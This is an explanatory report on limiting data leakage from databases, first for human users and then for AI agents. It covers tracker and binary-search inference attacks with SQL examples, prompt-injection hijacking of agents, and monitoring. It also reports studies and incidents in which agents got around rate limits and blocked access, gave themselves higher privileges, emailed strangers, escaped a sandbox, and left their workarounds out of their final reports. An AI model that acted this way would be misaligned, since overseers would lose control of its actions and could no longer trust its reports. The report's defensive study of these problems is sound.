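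The charity's monitoring had not flagged the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee noted that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the anonymous email. By late May, staff were working through audit logs going back to mid-2024 to find out what data had been exported. Daily monitoring of exports could help staff detect thefts sooner, but it only alerts them and doesn't block the export, so a 25 MB table would be gone long before anyone read the day's report.

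### When the data is too big to move quickly

The sellers exported tabular data, such as health records and survey answers. UK Biobank also holds the whole genome sequence of every participant, and it has never allowed anyone to download those. The sequences run to petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and storing a copy would cost millions of pounds a year. They did not appear in the listings, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the ban and how much to their size.

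Anthropic deliberately uses the large size of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to help protect them. In May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4, the company said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to send them out, which would give Anthropic a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. The company called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until even someone who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being caught.

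Some invented numbers show why the same limit is so much weaker for a customer database. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and the limit lets out one megabyte per second:

| What the thief wants | Size | Time to send it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | 1 TB | more than 11 days |
| 145.5 million people's records, at 1 KB each | 145.5 GB | about 40 hours |
| Alice's 50,000 accounts | 50 MB | 50 seconds |

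Eleven days gives a security team a fair chance to notice a theft. Forty hours might be enough for a good team, but the Equifax attackers went unnoticed for 76 days, so this limit would barely have slowed them down. The theft of Alice's accounts takes only 50 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to catch, and the limit could hardly be much lower if her colleagues also need to send ordinary files.

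The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic, which can be heavy even for a company whose main product is text. A billion answers of two kilobytes each total two terabytes, twice the size of the weights in the example. If a company capped only its total traffic, a thief could slowly send the weights out hidden among the answers. A cap is much more useful on a route that normally carries very little traffic, such as the connection from the system that stores the weights to the outside world, where even a few gigabytes would stand out.

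## How do many small permitted queries add up to a large leak?

A limit on rows or bytes caps the size of each answer, but a small answer can reveal a secret. This matters most when users can ask for totals, averages and counts, because a database can compute one of these from millions of rows and return a single row. Organizations often let users run such queries on data they may not read directly. A payroll system might show managers the total salary for an office but not any one person's salary. In the 1970s, researchers worked out how easily someone can deduce a person's salary from totals like these.

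### Subtracting two totals

Suppose the shop employs ten people:

| name | office | job | salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Leeds | account manager | 41,000 |
| Bob | Leeds | account manager | 39,000 |
| Carol | York | account manager | 43,000 |
| Dev | Leeds | driver | 28,000 |
| Ewa | York | driver | 27,000 |
| Frank | York | driver | 29,000 |
| Grace | Leeds | clerk | 25,000 |
| Hugo | York | clerk | 26,000 |
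| Ines | Leeds | clerk | 24,000 |
| Jon | York | clerk | 25,000 |

Managers may ask for the total salary of a group, but the database rejects the query if the group has fewer than two people or more than eight. Without the upper limit, a manager could subtract the total for nine people from the total for all ten to get the tenth person's salary.

One manager wants to know what Dev earns, and knows that Dev is the only driver in Leeds. Two queries are enough:

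```
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE office = 'Leeds';
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM staff WHERE office = 'Leeds' AND job <> 'driver';
```

The first query covers five people and returns 157,000. The second covers four and returns 129,000. The difference, 28,000, is Dev's salary. Each answer is one row long, so even a cap of one row would have allowed both.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, work through the same subtraction on a table of university salaries. They call a condition like "in Leeds and not a driver" a tracker, because it helps the user track down one person. This kind of tracker works only for Dev, but they also describe a general tracker that works for everyone. If the smallest permitted group is *k* people and the table has *n*, any condition that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. In the shop that means four to six people, so "in Leeds"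 qualifies. The manager can then get the total for any group *C* that is too small to ask about:

total(*C*) = total(Leeds or *C*) + total(York or *C*) − total(Leeds) − total(York)

The first two totals together count everyone once and the members of *C* a second time. Subtracting the other two totals, which together count everyone once, leaves the total for *C*. For Carol, the only account manager in York, that gives 200,000 + 150,000 − 157,000 − 150,000 = 43,000.

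Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist until the minimum passes a quarter of the table, and a variant with two conditions works up to a third. At that point the database refuses queries for about two-thirds of all possible group sizes, which makes it nearly useless for statistics. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 queries.

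### Halving the range

A database that answers only yes or no can still leak an exact number. Say the manager knows that Dev earns a whole number of thousands, from 0 to 63,000:

| Does Dev earn at least... | Answer | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000? | no | 0 to 31,000 |
| 16,000? | yes | 16,000 to 31,000 |
| 24,000? | yes | 24,000 to 31,000 |
| 28,000? | yes | 28,000 to 31,000 |
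| 30,000? | no | 28,000 or 29,000 |
| 29,000? | no | 28,000 |

Each yes-or-no answer halves the number of possibilities, so *q* questions can pick out one value among 2^*q*. A 16-digit card number takes at most 54 questions. A 64-bit value has about 18 quintillion possibilities but takes only 64 questions. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' queries whose default budget allows that many.

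This is a slow way to steal a whole database. Extracting one number from each of Alice's 50,000 accounts, at 64 queries per number, would take 3.2 million queries, or more than three and a half years at a cap of 100 queries an hour. Under the same cap, a thief could recover a 64-bit password or key in less than an hour. So a query cap provides some protection, but mainly for data that is valuable in bulk.

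### How many queries an attacker needs

The subtraction attack works because the two groups overlap almost completely. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied what happens if the database limits the overlap. In their model, every total covers exactly *k* records, any two totals share at most *r* records, and the attacker already knows *l* of the values. They proved that learning one more value takes at least

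1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r*

queries. To isolate one value, the attacker has to cancel out all the other unknown values in the first total, and a value can cancel only if it appears in a second total as well. The first total has *k* − *l* − 1 or more such values, and each further query can include at most *r* of them.

With groups of 100, an overlap of one record and no prior knowledge, the attacker needs at least 100 queries. If the database allows an overlap of 50, the minimum falls to three. Prior knowledge also lowers the minimum. At an overlap of one, it is 40 queries for an attacker who already knows 60 of the values. For an overlap of one and no prior knowledge, Dobkin and colleagues give a method that succeeds in 199 queries on any table of at least 9,901 records, which is within a factor of two of the minimum.

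A database that caps both the overlap and the number of queries can therefore guarantee that nobody works out an exact value. But it has to store every user's past queries, and the overlap rule blocks a lot of ordinary work. An analyst who has asked for the average salary in Leeds could not then ask for the average salary of account managers, because Alice and Bob are in both groups.

Another option is to make every answer slightly wrong, so that subtraction gives only a rough result. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that slight errors are not enough, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument. The attack is on a table of *n* people, each with one secret yes-or-no fact, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else in the table and asks how many people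 in various groups have the disease. The attacker then looks for a list of *n* guesses that fits all the answers, allowing for the errors. A list that is wrong about too many people will contradict the answer for some group, so any list that fits must be mostly right.

If the attacker asks about every possible group, and each answer is off by at most 5% of *n*, the resulting list is right for at least 80% of the people. That takes 2^*n* queries, which is impossible for all but tiny tables. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that recovers nearly everyone's secret if the errors are well below √*n*. It uses random queries, and the number needed grows only in proportion to *n*. In a table of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, so counts that are accurate to within a few people are far too accurate to protect their secrets.

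Some of the blog post's authors used such an attack on Diffix, a family of commercial systems built to prevent it. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated this kind of attack on a larger scale, which helped persuade it to change how it protected the 2020 census. A cap on queries would slow these attacks, since they need thousands of answers from a large table. The cap would have to be much lower to stop someone from subtracting one exact total from another, which takes only two answers.

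### When a refusal gives the answer

A database that remembers past queries can refuse one that would complete a leak, but the refusal itself can reveal the data. Shmatikov gives an example with salaries in the lecture slides *Query Auditing*. A user asks for the total of three people's salaries and gets 90,000. The user then asks for the highest of the three, and the auditor, the program that checks each query, refuses. If the highest salary were above 30,000, the answer would not have revealed anyone's exact salary, because the user could not tell who earned it. The answer would reveal exact salaries only if all three people earned 30,000, so the user can infer from the refusal that they do.

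*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed this problem. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new query using only that query, the past queries and their answers, without looking at the new answer. The user already has this information and could predict a refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing more about the data. In the example, the auditor has to refuse the question about the highest salary whatever the three people earn, because they might all earn the same. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses many queries that would have been harmless.

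Ordinary row caps have the same flaw. If the shop's database refuses any query that matches more than 100 customers, the user learns from each refusal that more than 100 customers match. A cap on the number of queries avoids this, since users can already predict when refusals will start by counting their own queries.

### Noise with a budget

Differential privacy adds random noise to every answer and keeps a running total of how much the answers could have revealed. Course slides from OpenDP, an open-source software project, credit the definition to Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith in 2006. Take two tables, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one row. A program *M* that answers queries is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs, every query *q* and every set *T* of possible answers,

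Pr[*M*(*x*, *q*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′, *q*) ∈ *T*].

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's row makes any given result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result learns very little about that row's contents, even if they know every other row.

The budget comes from a composition rule, which Cowan, Shoemate and Pereira (2024) prove in *Hands-On Differential Privacy*. If one answer satisfies the definition with ε₀ and a second with ε₁, the two together satisfy it with ε₀ + ε₁. An administrator can set a budget of 1, deduct 0.1 per query and stop after ten queries. The refusal leaks nothing, because it depends only on how much of the budget has been used. Adding up the deductions is often too cautious. Smith (2025) shows in *Advanced Composition* that under a slightly weaker definition, the total grows only with the square root of the number of queries.

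The effect on accuracy depends on the size of the group. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε to a count, or about 10 people when ε is 0.1. That hardly matters for a count of 40,000 customers. A salary total needs much more noise, enough to hide the largest salary anyone could have. If the shop sets that maximum at 60,000, the typical error at the same ε is 600,000, while the true total for Leeds is only 157,000. Differential privacy stops the manager from finding out what Dev earns, but it also makes the office total useless.

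Large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, but a lack of standards hampers its adoption. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organizations judge vendors' promises. Even with standards, differential privacy won't suit jobs that need exact records. The shop's support agent, for example, has to find a customer's exact address, so adding noise would make the result useless.

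### Weighting records by harm

For exact lookups, a system can instead count data more heavily against a limit if leaking it would do more harm. *M-Score* (Harel, Shabtai and colleagues, 2012) proposes a "misuseability weight", which scores how sensitive the data shown to a user is and how much harm the user could do with it. A related European patent application, *A method of estimating the potential damage of data leakage incident* (2013), calculates a raw score for each record and a factor for how well the record distinguishes one person from others.

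Say the shop gives a shoe order a score of 0.01 and a record of a serious illness a score of 1. If the details in an illness record fit 50 customers, the shop might divide its score by 50. A ceiling of 2 points per session would allow 200 shoe orders, or only two illness records that clearly identify someone. The shop could also score a live password above the ceiling, so no session could read one.

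Someone who knows the data has to set the scores, and a mistake can give the most harmful records low scores, which makes them easy to take. Scoring each answer separately also misses what answers reveal in combination. For example, both of the Leeds salary totals would get a low score. Vartanian and Shabtai's *TM-Score*, which extends the idea to text, criticizes leak-prevention products for similarly ignoring an insider's gradual exposure to more and more sensitive data.

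### What a limit has to count

A sound limit has to add up what a user has received over many queries. If it checks each query separately, it allows a user to make two permitted queries and subtract one result from the other to learn something neither reveals alone. Similarly, a cap on each transfer would have allowed the Equifax attackers to take data in small increments, as they did.

The limit should also count each fact only once. Suppose a support session needs five customer records and reads each of them four times. A cap on reads has to allow 20, and a thief can use those 20 reads to open 20 different records. A cap on distinct records can be set at five. Under differential privacy, the database adds random noise to its answers. If it adds fresh noise each time, a user can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to about a tenth. The database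 can instead store its first noisy answer and return it each time the question is repeated, without counting the repeats against the limit. The same fact is harder to recognize in a different form. For example, multiplying the average salary in Leeds by the five people who work there gives the Leeds total.

The count has to cover all the accounts that might act together. Two managers could each ask for one of the Leeds totals and share the answers, and neither manager's query history would look suspicious. Privacy budgets also add up across accounts. If one account has a budget of 1, the presence or absence of one person's record can make any result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Ten such accounts have a combined budget of 10, which raises the limit to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and guarantees almost no privacy. Charging every account to one shared budget prevents this, but then a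 single busy analyst can use up the whole company's budget.

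## How do AI agents differ from the human users these limits were made for?

An AI agent can use up a shared budget far faster than a busy analyst. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) write in *RATION* that ordinary access control assumes users work at a human pace, act in good faith and fear consequences. Agents undermine all three assumptions, although in some ways they are easier than people to restrict, record and stop.

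### How often agents query

*Agents Don’t Query Like Humans Do*, by the database company MotherDuck, compares queries that people wrote in its web interface with queries that agents sent through a separate connection. In the latest month, agents made 29 times as many queries as people, up from 6 times as many two months earlier. Organizations had twice as many agents as human users on average, so each agent made very roughly 15 times as many queries as each person. The median gap between queries was 4 seconds for agents and 60 seconds for people. The true difference may be smaller, because people who query through other programs don't appear in the human figures.

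This pace is a problem for caps on the number of queries. At one query a minute, a person never reaches the limit of 100 an hour in the MySQL example. An agent reaches it in under seven minutes. To let the agent work for the whole hour, the administrator would have to allow 900 queries. If each answer can hold 100 rows, a thief using the agent's login could then take 90,000 records an hour instead of 10,000, enough to copy all of Alice's 50,000 accounts within the hour.

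A cap on the size of each query might not need to rise for agents. In MotherDuck's data, the median agent query scanned 7,000 rows, compared with 200,000 for the median human query. Agents also run large queries, but they run so many small ones that their median is low.

Many of the small queries come from agents finding their way around an unfamiliar database. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases. The model attempted each task twice and got about half of the attempts right. The researchers then repeated the exercise with hints, such as which column held the relevant information. The table gives the average number of queries per attempt:

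| Purpose of the query | Without hints | With hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

When agents had no hints, more than half of their queries were exploratory. Hints cut the total number of queries by 18%, so a company that documents its database well for agents could set a somewhat lower cap. It could also exclude queries about the database's layout from the cap, since those reveal no customer's data, although some exploratory queries fetch sample rows.

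A tight cap on queries leads to more wrong answers. In another test by Liu and colleagues, two small models turned questions into database queries, and their success rate rose by 14% to 70% as they made more attempts. But the attempts overlapped heavily. Across 50 parallel attempts at the same question, often less than 10–20% of the steps in the query plans were distinct. The attempts probably read much the same data, so a cap on distinct records would have to rise far less for agents than a cap on queries would.

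### Parallel work and sub-agents

An agent can split its task among sub-agents that all query at once, while a person reads one answer at a time, even with several windows open. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the use of workflows with several agents grew 327% in four months among customers of the data company Databricks, though only 19% of the organizations had deployed agents at scale.

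If the shop caps each session at five customer records, an agent can get 100 records by starting 20 sub-agents, unless they all share one limit. The agent can do this without bad intent, since splitting up a large task is often sensible.

Compartments that depend on past reading have a similar problem. Brewer and Nash's access record has to follow the human user rather than the program. If each sub-agent had its own record, an agent could send one sub-agent to read each of two rival companies' files and then read both summaries. To prevent that, all the agents working on a task would have to share one record.

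### Steering and identical copies

Fraudsters trick clerks too, but agents read text from strangers all day and can mistake it for instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents through emails, code files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

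The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. But successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. At a constant 0.5%, an attacker who sends 200 emails can expect one to work. The competition had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are easier to fool than clerks.

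An agent hijacked by prompt injection can open only what it could open before, so hijacking does not directly weaken a compartment. But a prompt injection is easy to repeat, so a company should expect more hijacked sessions than stolen passwords, and a download limit on each session does not limit how many sessions are hijacked.

Identical copies of a model make this worse because they have much the same weaknesses. If a hundred clerks receive the same fraudulent email, some will probably see through it, and one may warn the others. Even different models share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found that certain attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. A model's output varies between runs, so one email won't necessarily hijack every session, but a company that sets its ceiling assuming few sessions will fail together could badly underestimate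 the loss.

A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person. The Defense Department's two-person rule for copying secret files works because a thief has to corrupt or fool both people. The same hostile text may well fool two copies of a model if both read it.

### Warnings and punishment

Hospitals often let staff open more records than they need, because a doctor may have to treat anyone, and trust them not to misuse that access. A warning can greatly reduce misuse. In 2018 a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission, and emailed a warning to 219 of them that same night. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that only 4 of the 219 (2%) did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email (40%). The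 hospital postponed all discipline until the trial ended.

In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat offences involved the same patient as before. This looks more like curiosity about particular people than theft, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a warning would stop someone who wants to sell the data. The role of punishment is also unclear. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on staff who felt more closely monitored. The survey measured what staff intended to do, not what they did.

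An agent has no job to lose, and it retains a warning only while the text is in its context window or a memory file. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report read entire configuration files and leaked passwords over ten sessions, despite past warnings. A developer can add the warning to the agent's standing instructions so that every later session receives it, but the model may still not follow it. Warnings are therefore a weaker safeguard on broad access for agents than for hospital staff, and software-enforced limits have to provide more of the protection.

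### When a limit provokes the agent

A clerk who reaches a download limit can ask a manager to raise it, but an agent may look for a way around the limit, even if nobody has attacked the agent. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary errors lead to this kind of behaviour.

They ran five agent systems in test environments that simulated seven problems. For example, a file or program component was missing, or the agent lacked permission to read a file. Other problems occurred online, such as a web page that didn't exist, loaded only partly, or returned a rate-limit message because the agent had made too many requests. The models came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The researchers sorted unsafe responses into 13 types, such as searching through unrelated private files, contacting strangers and weakening security settings. A language model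 labelled the runs. In a check of 260 cases, its labels for the type of behaviour matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time.

Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The same method found one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without errors. About half of the serious behaviours were missing from the agent's final report to the user. Giving the model more time to reason did not reduce them.

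The rate-limit results bear most directly on download limits. Four of the agent systems, all using GPT-5, ran this scenario 18 times each, and Jha and colleagues counted 44 cases of agents circumventing the block in the 72 runs. Each system had between 2 and 17 cases in its 18 runs, so the software around the model matters a great deal. In one run, repeated rate-limit messages kept an agent from fetching a dataset. The agent searched more and more widely, found the site owner's contact details and sent an unsolicited email asking for the data.

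Denying an agent access to a compartment can have the same effect. When agents lacked permission to read a file, the researchers counted 22 cases over 72 runs in which the agent sought higher privileges for itself. These counts include plans and failed attempts, but agents acted on most of their plans, and most attempts succeeded.

Every run behind the 65% figure contained an error, so the figure doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. Several of the systems also had full access to the computer's files and command line, and in the permission scenario agents could take administrator rights without a password. The shop's support agent, with three narrow tools, would have far fewer workarounds. The study therefore supports closing off other routes to the same data before adding a limit. If an agent can read both a customer table and its backup, a limit on the table alone may lead it to read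 the backup instead.

This is also a reason not to set limits so low that honest agents keep hitting them. Five of the 13 behaviours, including circumventing remote blocks, became steadily more common as OpenAI's models grew more capable, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The researchers considered stopping any agent that takes unusually many steps, because errors made runs two to three times as long and unsafe runs were longer still. A preliminary analysis suggested that this would prevent unsafe behaviour but also leave many more tasks unfinished.

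### Permissions, records and pauses

An employee's login has to cover everything the job might involve, but software can give an agent a new credential for each session, limited to one task. A support session about a missing parcel, for example, could open one customer's account and nothing else. Writing a separate role for every small task is impractical for staff, as companies with a role explosion have found, but software can generate permissions automatically. Compartments can therefore be much narrower for agents, provided the access each task needs can be determined in advance.

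*Summarizing Large Query Logs in Ettu* (Kul, Luong and colleagues, 2016) observes that narrow rules take a lot of work to create and make it harder for people to handle unexpected work. Administrators of large company databases regularly avoid them and monitor activity instead. An agent whose task changes halfway through would have the same trouble with narrow permissions as an employee.

Monitoring depends on good records. Databases can already log people's queries, but the logs can be too long for anyone to read. Kul and colleagues obtained one from a large US bank that had nearly 17 million queries in 19 hours. It is also hard to tell from a log why someone made a query. Kul and colleagues give the example of a Buffalo teller who withdraws a lot of money for a customer from California. This could be fraud, or the customer may have just moved and be buying a house.

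An agent's log can include the user's request, everything the agent read and every tool call, so an investigator can compare an action with the reason for it. The log can also show behaviour that the agent left out of its final report. Dziemian and colleagues caution that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so in practice software has to do most of the review.

Pausing an agent is easy, because the application runs every tool call and can delay one indefinitely. This makes low limits less disruptive. At the sixth customer record, the shop's software could stop the agent and ask a person to approve more, instead of refusing outright. But the pause has to be automatic, because a person may react too late. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. There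 is a little more time to stop an agent that is only reading data, but if someone takes five minutes to respond to an alert, an agent that queries every four seconds gets 75 more answers in the meantime.

### Starting afresh

An analyst can't forget a company's secret plans, so under Brewer and Nash's policy a firm needs a different analyst for each competing company. The firm could use one agent for all of them if each session started with an empty context window and nothing carried over. A fresh start also discards any instructions an attacker planted in the previous session. Both advantages disappear if the agent keeps memory between sessions.

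In one run in Jha and colleagues' study, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to analyse an online file that did not exist. It found that its access to certain websites was blocked, stopped, and recorded this in the project's memory. A setting that keeps an agent working until it reaches a goal then prompted it to continue. The agent got around the block and saved working instructions for doing so in the memory, where later agents could read them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

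Without memory, though, an agent can repeat a mistake indefinitely, as Udinmwen's coding assistant did. Liu and colleagues propose a shared memory in which agents store what they learn about a database, so that later agents don't have to explore it again. Judging by their experiment with hints, that should reduce the number of queries and allow a lower cap. But they envisage notes about individual rows and even single cells. If a note contains a customer's address, a later session can read it without permission to open the customer's record. The memory would need the same compartments as the database, and reads from it would have to count towards the same cap.

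### Learning what is normal

Unlike a fixed limit, which treats everyone with the same permissions alike, anomaly detection learns each user's habits and flags departures from them. Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)*, describe the usual two phases, in which the software builds a profile from a user's past queries and then compares new activity with it. The profile can cover the tables and columns in each query, circumstances such as the time of day and the number of queries, and the data returned.

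If Alice usually opens 30 accounts a day during office hours, a request for 5,000 accounts at three in the morning would stand out. An outside thief is more likely to be detected if he doesn't know her habits, but a patient thief who has learned them can imitate them, which security researchers call a mimicry attack.

A system called DetAnom works out in advance which queries an ordinary program can make and flags any others. Khan and colleagues note that this method does not extend to people, whose queries vary too much. Agents fall between the two, since they are programs but write their own queries.

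Security teams can still build profiles for AI agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that checks people's accounts for signs such as a new device or activity at an hour when the person almost never works. It checks non-human accounts for new connections between services, new destinations for outgoing data and abnormal volumes.

An agent is harder to identify when it works under a person's login. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and had the same pattern of connections. Rules based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither, so the detector had to recognize that the agent was contacting a language model to tell them apart.

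Even a correctly identified agent may not have one normal pattern of behaviour. Reading 200 orders is normal for preparing a monthly sales report but strange for answering a question about a parcel. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes more generally that some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to the task. An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent after a model upgrade.

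Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested which information helps detect attacks. Zavrak trained the detectors on labelled examples rather than on one agent's habits, and the main dataset had 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given only the tools the agent called, the length of the responses and a scrambled code for each request scored about 0.64 on tasks absent from their training. The best detector that used the text of the requests and responses scored 0.975.

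It makes sense that the text mattered so much, because most of these attacks changed what the agent sent or received without changing which tools it called. A bulk theft would probably be easier to spot without reading the text. The score without the text also rose to 0.898 when the test reused tasks from training. Zavrak regards this as memorization that inflates the result, but a support agent handles the same few kinds of task every day, so a company might benefit from that memorization.

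The best detector caught 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7% of normal sessions. If the shop ran 10,000 sessions a day and attackers hijacked ten of them, it would get about nine true alarms and 700 false ones. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the strongest detector caught only 61% and wrongly flagged 21%. These detectors all classify a session after it ends, so they can help an investigation but can't stop the first theft.

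There is also little data for building better profiles. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current agent software doesn't keep the cross-session records of normal behaviour that such monitoring needs. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that few datasets contrast normal with abnormal agent runs, and that general-purpose models have difficulty telling the two apart.

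Two incidents in October 2026 involved agents from outside the affected organizations. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an agent got into an internal sales tool at the software company WorkOS on October 25. WorkOS noticed on October 30, when the agent retrieved records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. In the other incident, agents that several AI developers were testing read personal data at Indian organizations, often using exposed credentials. India's cybersecurity agency said the organizations could not detect the access on their own, according to a statement relayed in Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In* (2026). The agency learned of the access from the developers' reports and its own search.

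## How is an agent's access to data and tools narrowed?

Unlike monitoring, narrow permissions can stop a misbehaving agent even if nobody has noticed the misbehavior. But someone has to decide what access to refuse, which is hard when an agent's job can change with every email it reads.

### One request at five levels

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access: the tools it can see, the steps at which it may call them, the arguments it may give them, the data it gets back and the permissions it passes on. Suppose the shop's support agent can now also issue refunds, open staff files and start sub-agents that browse the web. A customer, Nadia, asks where her parcel is.

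The shop's software sends the model a description of each tool, so it can start narrowing access by leaving out tools the task doesn't need. A question about a parcel requires the account and order lookups, email and perhaps the courier's website, but not refunds or staff files. This matters because models often pick a more powerful tool than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time.

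An agent may need a tool for only part of a task. The agent needs to send one email, at the end, so the software can block the email tool until an order lookup has succeeded, and block it again after one message.

Limits on the tools' arguments probably matter most in this example. Without them, the order lookup can open any customer's order. The software can require that the order belong to Nadia and that the email go to the address on her account. An attacker who hijacked the session could then make it send Nadia her own order details, which is harmless.

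The order record may also contain the last digits of her card, the shop's profit on the sale and a private note from the warehouse. The agent needs only the status and the delivery date. If the software passes on just those two fields, the rest never enters the context window and can't leak from it.

To find the parcel, the agent may start a sub-agent to read the courier's tracking page. The sub-agent needs a tracking number and a browser, but it should not inherit the agent's order lookup or email tool. Surapani and colleagues describe how a sub-agent can end up with too much access. A user allows an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service makes the payment because the credential it receives is valid.

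A macaroon is a type of token whose holder can add restrictions, such as an expiry time or a single permitted recipient, but can't remove any. The main agent can therefore give its sub-agent a more restricted copy of its own token.

The company also has to choose where to put these checks. Surapani and colleagues find that a check in software close to the model can use more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the database, which can often identify only the credential used for the request. In the shop's case, the agent software has Nadia's question about a parcel, while the database receives only the support agent's request for an order, unless the credential carries more information.

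### Credentials for one agent, one task and one customer

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends putting that information in separate layers of identity. In AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, there are four of them, which the shop could use like this:

| Identity | In the shop | What the shop can limit with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | the support agent, as distinct from the sales agent | which agent to investigate or switch off |
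| Service | the program that runs the agent | the most that any session can do |
| Transaction | this one session | order lookups, for the next 15 minutes |
| User | Nadia | rows that belong to her |

The session gets a temporary credential that can do less than the program's own account, and AWS suggests that it expire after 15 to 60 minutes. At the typical pace of one query every four seconds, an agent can still make 225 queries in 15 minutes. So the short expiry time mainly stops a thief from using a stolen credential weeks later. Until it expires, a thief can do whatever the credential permits, and one large query may be all the thief needs.

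An agent's program needs a starting credential to prove its identity before it can request a temporary one. If the starting credential also gives access to the customer table, a thief can use it without needing a temporary credential. Surapani and colleagues propose using the starting credential only to prove identity. A separate service then checks the user, the rules and the proposed call before it grants any authority to act.

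For the last row of the table, the shop can use row-level security to compare each order's customer number with Nadia's. Her number has to come from software that has verified her identity, not from the model.

Keeping the credential away from the agent also helps. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes a setup in which a separate program holds the password and adds it to the agent's request. If the agent still chooses the web address, someone who hijacks it can send the request, including the password, to their own server. McKerchar's stricter version fixes the address and format in advance, so the agent can only choose an operation and fill in its parameters. That agent can't try out a new service until somebody has written a tool for it, which is a drawback for some jobs but doesn't matter for answering parcel questions.

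### What a shared account undoes

Many companies connect an agent to the database through one account that all its users share. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example involving an agent that answers analysts' questions. A user asks it for a data dictionary, a guide to what each table contains, with sample rows from every tax table. The user's own account cannot open the table of taxpayers' personal details, but the agent's account can, so the guide includes real people's records.

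The request sounds routine, and the person does not have to trick the model. If the key to a shared account leaks, the company also has to cut off every agent and program that uses the account.

Wang and colleagues tested a related attack on six such agents, making 25 attempts on each. They planted false claims in the data about a user's identity or access rights and checked whether the agents acted on them. The attack succeeded in 24% to 56% of attempts on four open-source agents. It never succeeded on two commercial services, from Databricks and Google, which ran under the providers' default access controls.

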